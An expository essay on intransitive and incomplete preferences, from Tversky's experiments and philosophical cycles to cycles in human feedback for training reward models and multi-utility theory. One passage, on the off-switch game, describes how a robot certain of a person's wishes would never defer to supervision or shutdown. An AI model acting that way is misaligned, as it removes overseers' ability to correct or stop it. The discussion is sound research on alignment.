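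The cycle was the opposite of the one that picking the likelier winner would produce, but it fits regret theory, since Z's one large prize counts for more against Y's £10 than the two smaller losses do. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, estimated that 51% of the students really had this cycle, and that 34% and 38% had the corresponding cycle in two other sets. The average across all 11 sets was 18%. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, took the reanalysis as general support for the original findings.

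The 51% is less reliable than the other estimates because the model fitted that set of lotteries badly. Between the two rounds, the students had to rank all three lotteries from best to worst, and the number whose choices followed the common cycle then fell from 59 to 39. Ranking the lotteries may have changed some students' preferences.

Tversky's own data now also look more cyclic again. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed them together with four later versions of the experiment. About a fifth of all participants made choices best explained by a model in which people weigh differences in prize against differences in probability, but not in proportion to the size of those differences. There was strong evidence against transitive models for most of the participants whose choices strongly supported a cyclic version of this model.

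Ranyard and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Regenwetter and colleagues partly because they used a different kind of test. A significance test rejects transitivity only when the data would be very surprising if preferences were transitive. Ranyard and colleagues also compared how well transitive and cyclic models explain the data, and a cyclic model can do better even when a significance test doesn't reject transitivity. But the proportions they found can't be applied to people in general, because Tversky and at least one of the later experimenters had selected participants who seemed likely to choose in cycles.

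We learn little about how strong cycles are by counting them. In *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) split comparisons into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Suppose A beats B by 3 points, B beats C by 2, and C beats A by 1. These margins add up to 6 points, or 2 per comparison, which is the cyclic part. Subtracting it leaves differences of 1, 0 and −1, which fit a ranking where A scores 1 and B and C score 0. So far they have applied the method to contests for dominance between animals, and it would be useful to see it applied to human choices.

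### Would people want to correct their cycles?

Most of Tversky's participants said that people's preferences are and should be transitive, and some found it hard to believe that their own choices weren't. Tversky also cites a 1965 study of business executives, in which those who saw that their choices were intransitive tended to change them. These people seem to have regarded their intransitive choices as mistakes.

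Tversky nevertheless doubted that the behaviour was irrational. Weighing every attribute of a job, a house or a car takes effort, and ignoring small differences usually gives nearly the same answer. The shortcut fails badly mainly when somebody designs the options to exploit it, as Tversky did. On this view, taking shortcuts can be sensible, but because it sometimes leads to a choice the person would take back, the car buyer still has good reason to check the total before signing.

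Philosophers have looked for cycles that people would keep even after careful thought.

### The self-torturer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on preferences describes a 1990 example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a person agrees to wear a device that causes pain. The device has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week the wearer may turn the dial up by one setting and receive $10,000, or leave it where it is, but can never turn it down.

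Moving from setting 0 to setting 1 earns the wearer $10,000 and increases the pain only negligibly, so they prefer 1 to 0. For the same reason, they prefer 2 to 1, 3 to 2, and so on up to 1,000 over 999. At setting 1,000, they have $10 million but are in such agony that they would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. Their preferences therefore form a cycle of 1,001 settings.

This resembles the thousand cups of coffee that differ by a grain of sugar, except that a payment at each step turns indifference into a strict preference. Quinn thought that the wearer's preferences could be reasonable, and that the wearer should choose a sensible stopping point in advance and stop there, even though one more step would then look attractive. This advice is close to resolute choice, and raises the same question of why someone should turn down what they now prefer.

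Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy replied in 1997 that Quinn underestimates the harm of each step. The wearer may be unable to feel the difference between two neighbouring settings in a single comparison, but repeated trials could still reveal it. For example, if the wearer describes the pain as severe in 40 out of 100 trials at setting 600 and in 41 out of 100 at setting 601, turning the dial up adds one percentage point to the chance of severe pain at any given moment. Over the rest of a life, that could easily be too much extra pain to accept for $10,000.

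Some steps must make a difference of this kind, since otherwise setting 1,000 would hurt no more than setting 0. Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore argued similarly in 2006 that if every setting felt exactly like the one before, the last would feel exactly like the first, and the story would contradict itself.

Suppose the wearer could in principle put a dollar value on avoiding the pain at each setting. If avoiding the pain at setting 1,000 is worth more than $10 million, the average step adds more than $10,000 worth of pain, so the wearer should refuse at least one step. Quinn could object that this calculation puts pain and money on a single scale, which already guarantees transitivity. But the trials give the wearer a reason to reject the original claim that each step adds almost no pain, and without that claim there is little reason to think every step is worth taking.

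The wearer may never learn exactly where to stop, because small amounts of pain are hard to measure. A person can have this practical problem without having cyclic preferences.

### From torture to mosquito bites

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin developed a harder kind of example in the 1990s, in which the steps are large enough to notice. It starts with two years of torture. The next option is a slightly less intense pain that lasts much longer, and so on until the last option is a very mild discomfort, such as a few extra mosquito bites a month, for an enormously long time. Three claims about these options seem plausible:

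1. Any pain is less bad than a slightly milder one that lasts, say, twice as long.
2. A limited number of such steps leads from torture to mosquito bites.
3. Two years of torture is worse than mosquito bites for any length of time.

The first two claims imply that each option is worse than the one before. If "worse than" is transitive, the mosquito bites are worse than the torture, which contradicts the third claim. Rachels and Temkin conclude that we should take seriously the possibility that "worse than" isn't transitive.

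Temkin suggests that this could happen because different factors matter in different comparisons. When two pains are similar in intensity, we care about how long each lasts. When one is torture and the other is a mosquito bite, the difference in kind matters so much that no amount of extra time makes up for it. There may then be no fact about how bad a pain is independent of what we compare it with. In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) also argues that some intransitive preferences are rational, because choice is essentially comparative and the value of a difference needn't be proportional to its size. Tversky's theorem shows how easily such comparisons produce cycles.

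The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simpler case in which different factors decide different comparisons. Three boxes of Christmas ornaments each contain a red, a green and a blue ball. Someone prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball. In each comparison, they like the two boxes' balls of the other colours equally.

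This example depends on small differences after all. The person prefers the first red ball to the second, but likes the third exactly as much as either. These preferences already violate transitivity, as do those of the coffee drinker who can't taste a single grain of sugar. If the person looked more carefully and found the third red ball slightly less attractive than the first, one of the ties the cycle depends on would disappear. Torture and mosquito bites raise a harder problem because nobody has overlooked a difference between the pains.

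### Is "better than" transitive by definition?

John Broome argues that "better than" is transitive because of what it means. If one person is taller than a second, who is taller than a third, we know without measuring that the first is taller than the third. Broome thinks every comparative of this form works the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Donald Davidson compared preference to length and argued that we must interpret "preferred to" as transitive for it to mean anything.

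If Broome is right, the three claims can't all be true, and we have to work out which is false. Broome is especially suspicious of judgements about very large numbers. Suppose we start with two years of torture at an intensity of 100, and each step lowers the intensity by 1 and doubles the duration. After 99 steps, the duration is about 10³⁰ years, roughly a hundred billion billion times the age of the universe. We may be confident that mosquito bites for that long would be better than two years of torture only because we can't imagine so many years.

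A defender of the cycle can avoid the word "better" by asking which of two lives a person ought to choose. If the person ought to choose torture over the second life, the second over the third, and so on, but mosquito bites over torture, then redefining "better" won't help the person decide. Broome's argument is also about what is better rather than what people prefer, so even if betterness is transitive by definition, someone can have cyclic preferences, as some of the students choosing between lotteries seem to. Broome would say that those preferences can't all match what is better.

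### A faulty shortcut

According to Voorhoeve and Binmore, the first claim is appealing because people use a shortcut much like the one Tversky described. When two options are similar in one respect and very different in another, people tend to ignore the similarity and decide by the difference. A pain of intensity 100 is similar to one of intensity 99, but four years is very different from two, so the longer pain seems worse. Torture and mosquito bites are similar in neither respect, so the shortcut no longer applies and people have to think about how much each matters. Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that rational people will revise their preferences once they see what the shortcut leads to.

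This explains the car buyer's choices well, and it explains why the self-torturer would keep turning the dial. It is less conclusive about torture, because there is no independent measure of how bad a pain is. In Tversky's gambles, we can use each gamble's average winnings to work out how much money people lose by taking the shortcut. But when people think four years of pain at intensity 99 is worse than two years at 100, we can't check whether they have ignored the difference in intensity or correctly judged that the extra two years outweigh it.

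In an earlier paper, from 2003, Binmore and Voorhoeve compared the argument to Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles seems never to catch a tortoise because he must complete infinitely many steps. Infinitely many steps can cover only a limited distance. Suppose, for example, that a pain's badness is its intensity multiplied by t/(1 + t), where t is its duration in years.

| Intensity | Years | Badness |
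|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 90 | 2 | 60 |
| 80 | 4 | 64 |
| 70 | 20 | 66.7 |

Each pain is milder than the one above it but lasts long enough to be worse, and the series could continue forever with smaller and smaller reductions in intensity. But a pain's badness is always less than its intensity, so no pain with an intensity below 50 can be worse than the first. One can therefore consistently believe both that every pain is less bad than some milder, longer one and that mosquito bites are never as bad as torture.

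Rachels and Temkin can reply that their steps don't shrink. In the table, reducing the intensity by another 10 would bring it to 60, and no duration would make that pain worse than the one with a badness of 66.7. Anyone who accepts a formula like this must say that at some point a modest reduction in pain outweighs any increase in duration.

The case of torture and mosquito bites is therefore harder to answer than the others. The self-torturer's cycle depends on ignoring small increases in pain, and the ornaments case depends on treating small differences as ties. A broker can rationally choose portfolios in a cycle, but the broker wants the reward, and the chance of getting it depends on which portfolio is the alternative. Similarly, if someone cares about regret, £10 when the other bet would have paid £20 may be a different outcome from £10 when it would have paid nothing, in which case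 the cycle disappears.

Two years of torture can't be redescribed so easily. To keep transitivity, a person has to accept either that enough mosquito bites are worse than torture or that, somewhere along the series, a slightly milder pain is less bad than the one before it, even if it lasts twice as long. The second seems easier to accept, because people rarely have firm views about every step in a series of a hundred pains, and only one of those views has to be wrong.

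## What happens when the human feedback used in training is cyclic or incomplete?

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when every member's preferences are transitive. This matters for language models because developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit one set of scores to them. No set of scores can represent a cycle, so fitting the scores discards some of the information in the comparisons, and the resulting ranking can depend on which answers the developer chose to compare.

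### Fitting scores to comparisons

In the usual procedure, a language model writes two answers to a prompt and a person, called an annotator, picks the better one. The developer collects many of these choices and fits a reward model to them, most often with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

log-odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B).

Here r(A) is A's score, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If annotators prefer A to B by three to one, the log-odds are ln 3, or about 1.10, so A should score 1.10 more than B. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

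The formula puts a strong condition on the data. For any three answers,

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0,

because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The log-odds around any loop of comparisons must therefore sum to zero. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves the converse too. If the log-odds around every loop sum to zero, some set of scores reproduces all the comparisons exactly.

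This condition is stricter than transitivity. If A beats B by three to one and B beats C by two to one, A must beat C by exactly six to one. If A beats C by only four to one, no scores fit, even though the majority preferences are transitive.

### Three annotators and one cycle

The best-known failure goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose three annotators rank three answers as follows:

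| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preference is therefore cyclic, even though each annotator's preferences are transitive. The log-odds in each comparison are ln 2, or about 0.69, so they sum to about 2.08 around the loop instead of zero.

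The best fit gives all three answers the same score because they play identical roles in the cycle and only one set of scores fits best (apart from an added constant). The reward model then predicts an even split on every pair. A developer who looked only at the scores would wrongly conclude that the annotators were indifferent, even though each of them has preferences.

That result assumes the developer collected all three comparisons equally often. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, use the same example to show that the choice of pairs can otherwise determine which option scores highest. If the data contain only A against B and B against C, A gets the highest score and C the lowest. The reward model then predicts that A beats C by four to one, though A actually loses to C by two to one. Leaving out A against B instead puts B on top,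 and leaving out B against C puts C on top.

### What the fitted scores recover

Training produces scores even when no set of scores fits the feedback. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, weighting each pair by how often annotators compared it.

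With unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score, the scores rank answers by how often each one beats a randomly drawn rival, which voting theorists call the Borda score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. If an answer's actual win rate differs from the model's prediction, adjusting its score improves the fit, so at the best fit the two rates are equal for every answer. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

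Average win rates can overrule a majority. Xing gives an example in which A really is the best answer and C the worst, and most annotators get every comparison right:

| Comparison | Share who prefer the first | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 0.4 |
| A against C | 60% | 0.4 |
| B against C | 88% | 2.0 |

A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 88% of the time. A's average win rate is therefore 60%, while B's is (40% + 88%)/2 = 64%, so the fitted scores rank B first. These preferences contain no cycle, but they violate what Okahara and colleagues call strong stochastic transitivity, which Bradley–Terry requires. Under that condition, since A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as the more lopsided of those two pairs, which is 88% of the time rather than 60%.

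Xing's explanation is that annotators have limited attention. Two answers may split the vote because they are about equally good, or because one contains a serious mistake that few annotators notice. Bradley–Terry treats both cases as a small difference in quality. Collecting more votes of the same kind won't show which case it is, because both can produce the same percentages.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, this ranks answers by the number of contests they win, which would put A first in Xing's example. The same method leaves Condorcet's three answers tied, with one win each.

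Win rates also depend on how many versions of an answer are in the data. Suppose the data in Condorcet's example also includes a paraphrase of B, and annotators split evenly between B and its paraphrase. A now has two rivals that it usually beats and one that it usually loses to, so its average win rate rises from 50% to 56%. B stays at 50% and C falls to 44%. A comes first only because the language model worded B in two ways, which language models often do. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that are similar to others in the data, but someone still has to decide which answers count as similar.

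A practical reward model can do even worse and reverse a unanimous preference. This can't happen when each answer's score can be set independently, but a practical model computes every score from features of the text using the same adjustable numbers. Suppose a model uses only length, so that the score is the word count times one adjustable number. Every annotator prefers a 100-word answer to a 120-word one, but prefers a 500-word answer to both. The two comparisons with the 500-word answer dominate the fit and make the number positive, so the 120-word answer outscores the 100-word one. Real reward models use far richer features, but the survey reports proofs that the same kind of reversal can occur in linear reward models in general and in some more complicated ones.

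### How often does real feedback contain cycles?

Cycles in human feedback appear to be real but small, according to the best measurement so far. Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the squared variation in the log-odds of one model beating the other. Random noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would reach 4.2% less than one time in a hundred.

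After a correction for noise, the best single set of scores loses only about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a maximum of one bit. But these are cycles between models, averaged over every prompt and every voter. Averaging can create cycles, for instance if one model is better at code and another at poetry. It could also hide cycles between answers to a single prompt, which are the answers a reward model has to rank.

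Some developers use language models as annotators, and the models' judgements also contain cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M*, a 2026 data set of long answers to questions, reports cycles in 4.7% of GPT-4o's judgements, 12.2% of Llama-4's and 15.3% of Gemini-2.5's. These figures describe models from 2024 and 2025, not human feedback.

According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), cycles typically appear between answers that are nearly tied, on subjective tasks with several defensible answers, and where groups of annotators disagree. Its developers look for labels that create a cycle and contradict a trusted reward model, then correct them or give them less weight. This seems sensible for near ties, but where groups disagree, it settles the dispute in favour of the answer the trusted model already scored higher.

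### A number for each pair

The alternative is to give a number to each pair of options instead of each option. In the 1980s the decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed a theory of preference around a function φ(X, Y), which is positive when X is preferred to Y and negative when Y is preferred to X. Swapping the options only changes the sign:

φ(Y, X) = −φ(X, Y).

Mathematicians call such a function skew-symmetric. If φ(X, Y) equals u(X) − u(Y), an ordinary utility function u describes the preferences, but other choices of φ can describe a cycle. To compare two lotteries, Fishburn pairs every outcome of one with every outcome of the other and averages φ over the pairs, weighted by their probabilities.

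A cycle has no best option, but in this theory there is always a lottery that no other lottery beats. This follows from a theorem of von Neumann's about two-player games. Halpern and colleagues trace these lotteries, called maximal lotteries, to Germain Kreweras and then to Fishburn.

For Condorcet's annotators, let φ(X, Y) be the share who prefer X minus the share who prefer Y, so each answer beats the next by 1/3. Suppose a policy gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Its average margin depends on its rival:

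| Rival always answers | Policy's average margin |
|---|---|
| A | (c − b)/3 |
| B | (a − c)/3 |
| C | (b − a)/3 |

If no rival can win, none of these can be negative, so c must be at least b, a at least c, and b at least a. The three probabilities must therefore be equal, and since they sum to 1, each is 1/3, as in rock, paper, scissors. A policy that always answers A would lose to one that always answers C.

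A paraphrase of B no longer helps A. The policy still outputs A and C a third of the time each, and B and its copy share the remaining third. This protection covers only exact copies, and Halpern and colleagues warn that near copies can still change these probabilities.

The lottery doesn't satisfy everyone either. Whichever answer the policy draws, two of the three annotators would rather have had one particular alternative.

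### Nash learning

In 2024 Rémi Munos and colleagues applied this idea to language models as Nash learning from human feedback. The developer first trains a preference model, which reads a prompt and two answers and predicts how likely an annotator is to prefer the first. The developer then trains the language model against versions of itself, using the preference model to compare their answers. The aim is a policy that no other policy beats on average. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that a preference model built from a difference between two scores reduces to Bradley–Terry.

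Nash learning has one clear theoretical advantage in how much people like the answers they get. Comparisons don't show how strongly an annotator feels, because an annotator who reliably spots the better answer will pick it whether it is slightly or much better. Suppose each annotator's liking for an answer runs from 0 to 1, and η measures how sharply their choices respond to differences in liking. Halpern and colleagues report that when η is large, the best possible average liking can be about η/2 times what Nash learning achieves, and that no method using one comparison per annotator can guarantee a smaller ratio. For the standard method, without any pull towards the original model, the worst-case ratio is at least about η. These worst cases don't show which method people would like more in practice.

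Nash learning also doesn't help minorities when preferences form no cycle. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two answers that split annotators 51 to 49. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the standard method and Nash learning both always give the majority's answer, and both switch completely if two annotators in a hundred change their minds. Two answers can't form a cycle, so the Nash lottery doesn't mix them. Kim and colleagues propose a method that gives each group's favourite answer a chance tied to the group's size, which they estimate from the comparisons.

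Training is also harder because the opponent keeps changing as the model learns, which Pásztor and colleagues say can slow or prevent convergence. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, show that standard iterative versions can do exponentially worse as the developer weakens the pull towards the original model, and propose extra exploration to avoid this. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that one algorithm converges to the right policy if some unbeatable policy gives every possible answer a positive probability. Condorcet's three answers meet that condition, but would no longer meet it if a gibberish answer that loses to all three were added.

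Random answers may be a drawback, since someone who asks a medical question twice probably wants the same answer, although Munos and colleagues consider the variety an advantage of their method. Pásztor and colleagues suggest training two models, one to give a first answer and another to receive that answer and produce one that annotators would prefer. In Condorcet's example, the second model would reply to A with C, to C with B and to B with A. A user with a clear favourite could stop on reaching it, after at most two revisions. In experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters, the second model's answers beat those from both standard training and Nash learning, though it had the advantage of receiving a draft.

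### Answers as arrows

Running a preference model on every pair takes a lot of compute, because 100 answers make 4,950 pairs. General preference models avoid this by computing a list of numbers once for each answer, then comparing each pair by combining their lists with a skew-symmetric formula that takes little compute.

In the simplest case, each list has two numbers, so we can draw an answer as an arrow of length 1 on a flat page. The log-odds that X beats Y are then proportional to the sine of the anticlockwise angle from X to Y. If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart, that sine is about 0.87. With a constant of proportionality of about 0.8, the log-odds are 0.69, or odds of 2 to 1, so the three arrows reproduce Condorcet's cycle.

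If everyone prefers a fourth answer, D, to all three, then A, B and C must all lie within the half-circle anticlockwise from D's arrow, which is impossible when their three arrows are spread evenly round the circle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that longer lists help, but that lists of any fixed length can't represent some cycles together with an answer that beats every member. This is an awkward weakness, because plainly better answers are presumably much more common than cycles.

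Their solution is to add an ordinary score:

log-odds that X beats Y = r(X) − r(Y) + cyclic part.

A high enough score lets D beat all three while the arrows keep the cycle. Okahara and colleagues use the same kind of split for contests between animals. The combined model, built on the small language model Gemma-2B-it, improved on the baselines by 1.23% on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick out good answers. A gain of that size is consistent with the Chatbot Arena result, where the cyclic part was small.

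### When annotators can't choose

A preference model still assumes that annotators can choose the better answer. Suppose a patient asks about a diagnosis, and one answer is accurate but blunt while the other is kinder but vague. An annotator may find the two incomparable, but most feedback forms require a choice anyway.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that forcing a perfectly rational annotator to choose between answers makes the annotator look error-prone. In their model, the annotator has two utility functions, say one for accuracy and one for kindness, and prefers an answer only if it is better on both. If the functions disagree, the annotator prefers neither answer, which is called a preferential gap. An annotator who has to choose anyway combines the two functions using a weight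 that varies a little each time, so their choice between the same two answers can change and look like an error.

Say the blunt answer is 2 points better on accuracy and 2 points worse on kindness, and the weight on accuracy is w. The annotator picks the blunt answer when

2w − 2(1 − w) > 0,

which means when w is above 1/2. If w averages 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.1, that happens about 69% of the time. A learner that assumes one utility function will conclude that the annotator slightly prefers the blunt answer and picks the wrong one 31% of the time. In fact the annotator has made no mistakes. When one answer is better on both counts, the same annotator picks it every time, so the apparent errors cluster where the two values conflict.

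The proof matters most for a robot that must decide whether to accept supervision. In a game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised, the robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a person who can approve the action or switch the robot off. If the person never makes mistakes, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives. But if the person does make mistakes and the robot is certain what the person wants, deferring is never best, since the person might wrongly reject a good action. Forced choices make a person who never makes mistakes look like one who does, so a robot that is certain what the person wants will never defer to them.

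Benavoli and colleagues would let people answer "incomparable" and have the robot learn several utility functions. Deferring to an error-free person is then never worse than acting alone. The cost is that the robot often can't rank its own options, and Benavoli and colleagues expect it to ask for help more often. (They also recommend lexicographic utilities to make shutdown commands override everything else.)

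The argument depends heavily on how certain the robot is. A robot that keeps track of what it doesn't know may defer even to someone who makes mistakes. A reward model in ordinary training also never decides whether to defer to anyone. Benavoli and colleagues call current alignment methods flawed from the start, but for today's language models the proof supports a narrower criticism, that when people are forced to choose, conflicts between their values are recorded as noise.

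Adding a "tie" button wouldn't fix this, because annotators would press it for gaps in their preferences as well as for real ties. About 31% of the Chatbot Arena votes were ties, and the votes don't show how many were really gaps. The developer could find out by using a version of the dollar test, in which one answer is improved slightly and the annotator is asked again.

### Are preferences the right target?

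Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think the trouble starts earlier, with the decision to treat preferences as basic. They criticise four assumptions that most work on alignment shares to some degree:

- people act roughly as if maximising a utility or reward function;
- a rational agent, human or artificial, maximises expected utility;
- an AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences;
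- an AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that a utility function leaves out the possibility that some values, perhaps accuracy and kindness, have no common measure. A utility function also leaves out what the values mean. If one annotator marks an answer down because it is cruel and another because it is false, the score is the same. The paper also argues that rational agents need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable.

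Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant. They want everyone affected to negotiate those standards. The standards for a medical assistant might require it to state a diagnosis accurately even if most annotators prefer a comforting answer.

This deals well with preferences that nobody should act on, but people's views still have to be combined. Halpern and colleagues make this point about methods that train a model on a written list of principles. Somebody has to combine people's preferences about which principles to include, and somebody has to use judgement when two principles conflict. Three negotiators choosing between three drafts of a standard can rank them exactly as Condorcet's annotators rank A, B and C.

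## Can a partial ordering replace a total one?

A partial ordering can replace a total one in many choices, because an agent can reject any option it likes less than an available alternative without ranking every pair. But several options often remain, and the agent then needs a way other than its preferences to choose among them.

The three negotiators with Condorcet's rankings could avoid a cycle by counting one draft as preferred to another only when all three prefer it. They don't all agree on any pair of drafts, so the group would have three preferential gaps. It would still reject a fourth draft that everyone ranked below the others, but it would have no preference among the original three.

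### Do gaps exist?

Philosophers use a version of the dollar test to argue that some options really are unranked. Joseph Raz's example is a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong too. Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument and gave it a general form:

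1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the version about preferences to the 1950s, when Luce presented it and credited Howard Raiffa.

One reply is that the person doesn't know enough. Someone who thinks either career might be better would still be unsure after a small rise in the lawyer's salary, so ignorance produces the same hesitation as a real gap in the ordering. This is a good objection if the question is which career is better, but it is weaker if the question is what the person prefers, because someone who can't work out which career is better may have no preference for now.

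Those who accept the argument disagree about what it shows. Raz concludes that the careers are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, thinks they may still be comparable by a fourth relation, being on a par. Chang's example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo using an imagined series of sculptors. The series starts with Michelangelo, and each sculptor is slightly less creative than the one before. The last is plainly less creative than Mozart, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks that a small difference of one kind can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

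The example of the thousand cups of coffee shows that a claim can seem safe for one small step but fail over many. This is a reason to be careful with Chang's argument, which depends on such a claim holding for every step.

In *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, Broome compares "better than" to "redder than". Sometimes neither of two colours seems redder than the other, yet they don't seem equally red. Broome thinks this is because "redder" has no precise boundary. On this view, when two careers are hard to compare, one may be better or they may be equal, but nothing settles which. Broome's best-known argument relies on a "collapsing principle". Roughly, if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. Several philosophers have published counterexamples, and Broome describes the chapter's arguments as inconclusive.

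None of these positions implies that a person must have gaps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rabinowicz defines two things as on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. Someone who prefers law and someone who prefers music would then both be reasonable, and so, presumably, would someone with no preference. The small-improvement argument is therefore best used to defend people who have gaps against the claim that a rational person must rank everything.

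The mathematician Robert Aumann also doubted that claim, and in 1962 he called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. People violate the other axioms too, but those at least look right as ideals, while Aumann found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, quotes the passage as a reason to drop completeness from a theory of choices that depend on quantum measurements.

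### One function that hides the gaps

Suppose a graduate gives each job two scores based on pay and fulfilment, one weighted towards pay and the other towards fulfilment.

| Job | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| A: law | 8 | 2 |
| A+: law with a small rise | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| B: music | 3 | 7 |
| C: data entry | 2 | 1 |

The graduate prefers one job to another only if it does at least as well on both scores and better on at least one. So A+ beats A, and every other job beats C. But A (law) and B (music) are unranked, because A is 5 points ahead on the first score and 5 points behind on the second. The rise adds only half a point to each score, so A+ and B are unranked too. If further rises added as much, A would need ten in total to reach 13 and 7 and beat B.

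Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, looked for a single utility function to fit preferences like these. The function must give a higher expected utility to any lottery the agent strictly prefers to another, and the same expected utility to any two lotteries the agent is indifferent between. Economists now call this an Aumann utility. Adding the graduate's two scores produces one, with 11 for A+, 10 for A and B, and 3 for C.

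The sum preserves every preference the graduate has but adds others, by tying A with B and ranking A+ above B. A different Aumann utility, with a weight of 0.4 on the first score and 0.6 on the second, gives 4.9 for A+, 4.4 for A, 5.4 for B and 1.4 for C, which puts music above both law jobs. Someone who saw only one of these functions couldn't tell which of its rankings the graduate holds.

Even finding one such function can be difficult. In a correction, Aumann (1964) withdrew a theorem from his original paper as false. The theorem does hold if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, as they do for the graduate, or if the preferences meet a stronger continuity condition.

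### A set of functions that must agree

In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern admitted that people may be unable to decide between some options. They thought a theory without completeness would need utilities with several dimensions, which keep more information than a single number. They called this "more complicated and less satisfactory" and left it undeveloped. Aumann thought they had in mind a mapping from options to such utilities, but he couldn't see how to work it out.

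Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, worked it out by using a set of utility functions, U. Such a set represents an agent's preferences when, for any lotteries X and Y,

X is at least as preferred as Y if and only if EUᵤ(X) ≥ EUᵤ(Y) for every u in U,

where EUᵤ is the expected utility calculated with the function u. This is a multi-utility representation. If some functions favour X and others favour Y, the agent has a gap.

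Their theorem keeps transitivity and independence, drops completeness, and needs a slightly stronger form of continuity. If one sequence of lotteries converges to X and another converges to Y, and each lottery in the first is at least as preferred as its counterpart in the second, then X must be at least as preferred as Y. When there are finitely many outcomes, preferences over lotteries meet these conditions if and only if some set of utility functions represents them. The theorem also covers many infinite sets of outcomes, such as all sums of money between zero and a million dollars.

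Without completeness, an agent can leave some lotteries unranked, as the triangle of lotteries over three outcomes illustrates. An expected-utility maximiser has one straight indifference line through each point, with better lotteries on one side and worse ones on the other. An agent with two utility functions that don't always agree has two such lines crossing at the point, which divide the triangle into four wedges. Lotteries in one wedge are better by both functions, and those in the opposite wedge are worse by both. Lotteries strictly inside the other two wedges are unranked against the point. Adding functions that disagree further narrows the ranked wedges.

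Dubra and colleagues prove that the set is nearly unique. Adding the sum of the graduate's two scores to the set, or any other weighted combination without negative weights, leaves the preferences unchanged, because an option that is at least as high as another on both scores is also at least as high on the combination. Two sets of functions represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same combinations (together with added constants and limits of such combinations). If the preferences are complete, this reduces to the familiar result that one utility function is enough and only its zero and unit are arbitrary.

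Instead of requiring every function to agree, one could require agreement from at least one. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, compare the two rules for agents who are unsure about probabilities. If every probability distribution the agent considers must agree, preferences remain transitive but are generally incomplete, whereas if one is enough, they remain complete but are generally not transitive. The same is true of the graduate's scores. If one favourable score were enough, A would tie with B, and B with A+, yet A+ would still beat A. The sugar drinker who can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups has the same pattern of preferences.

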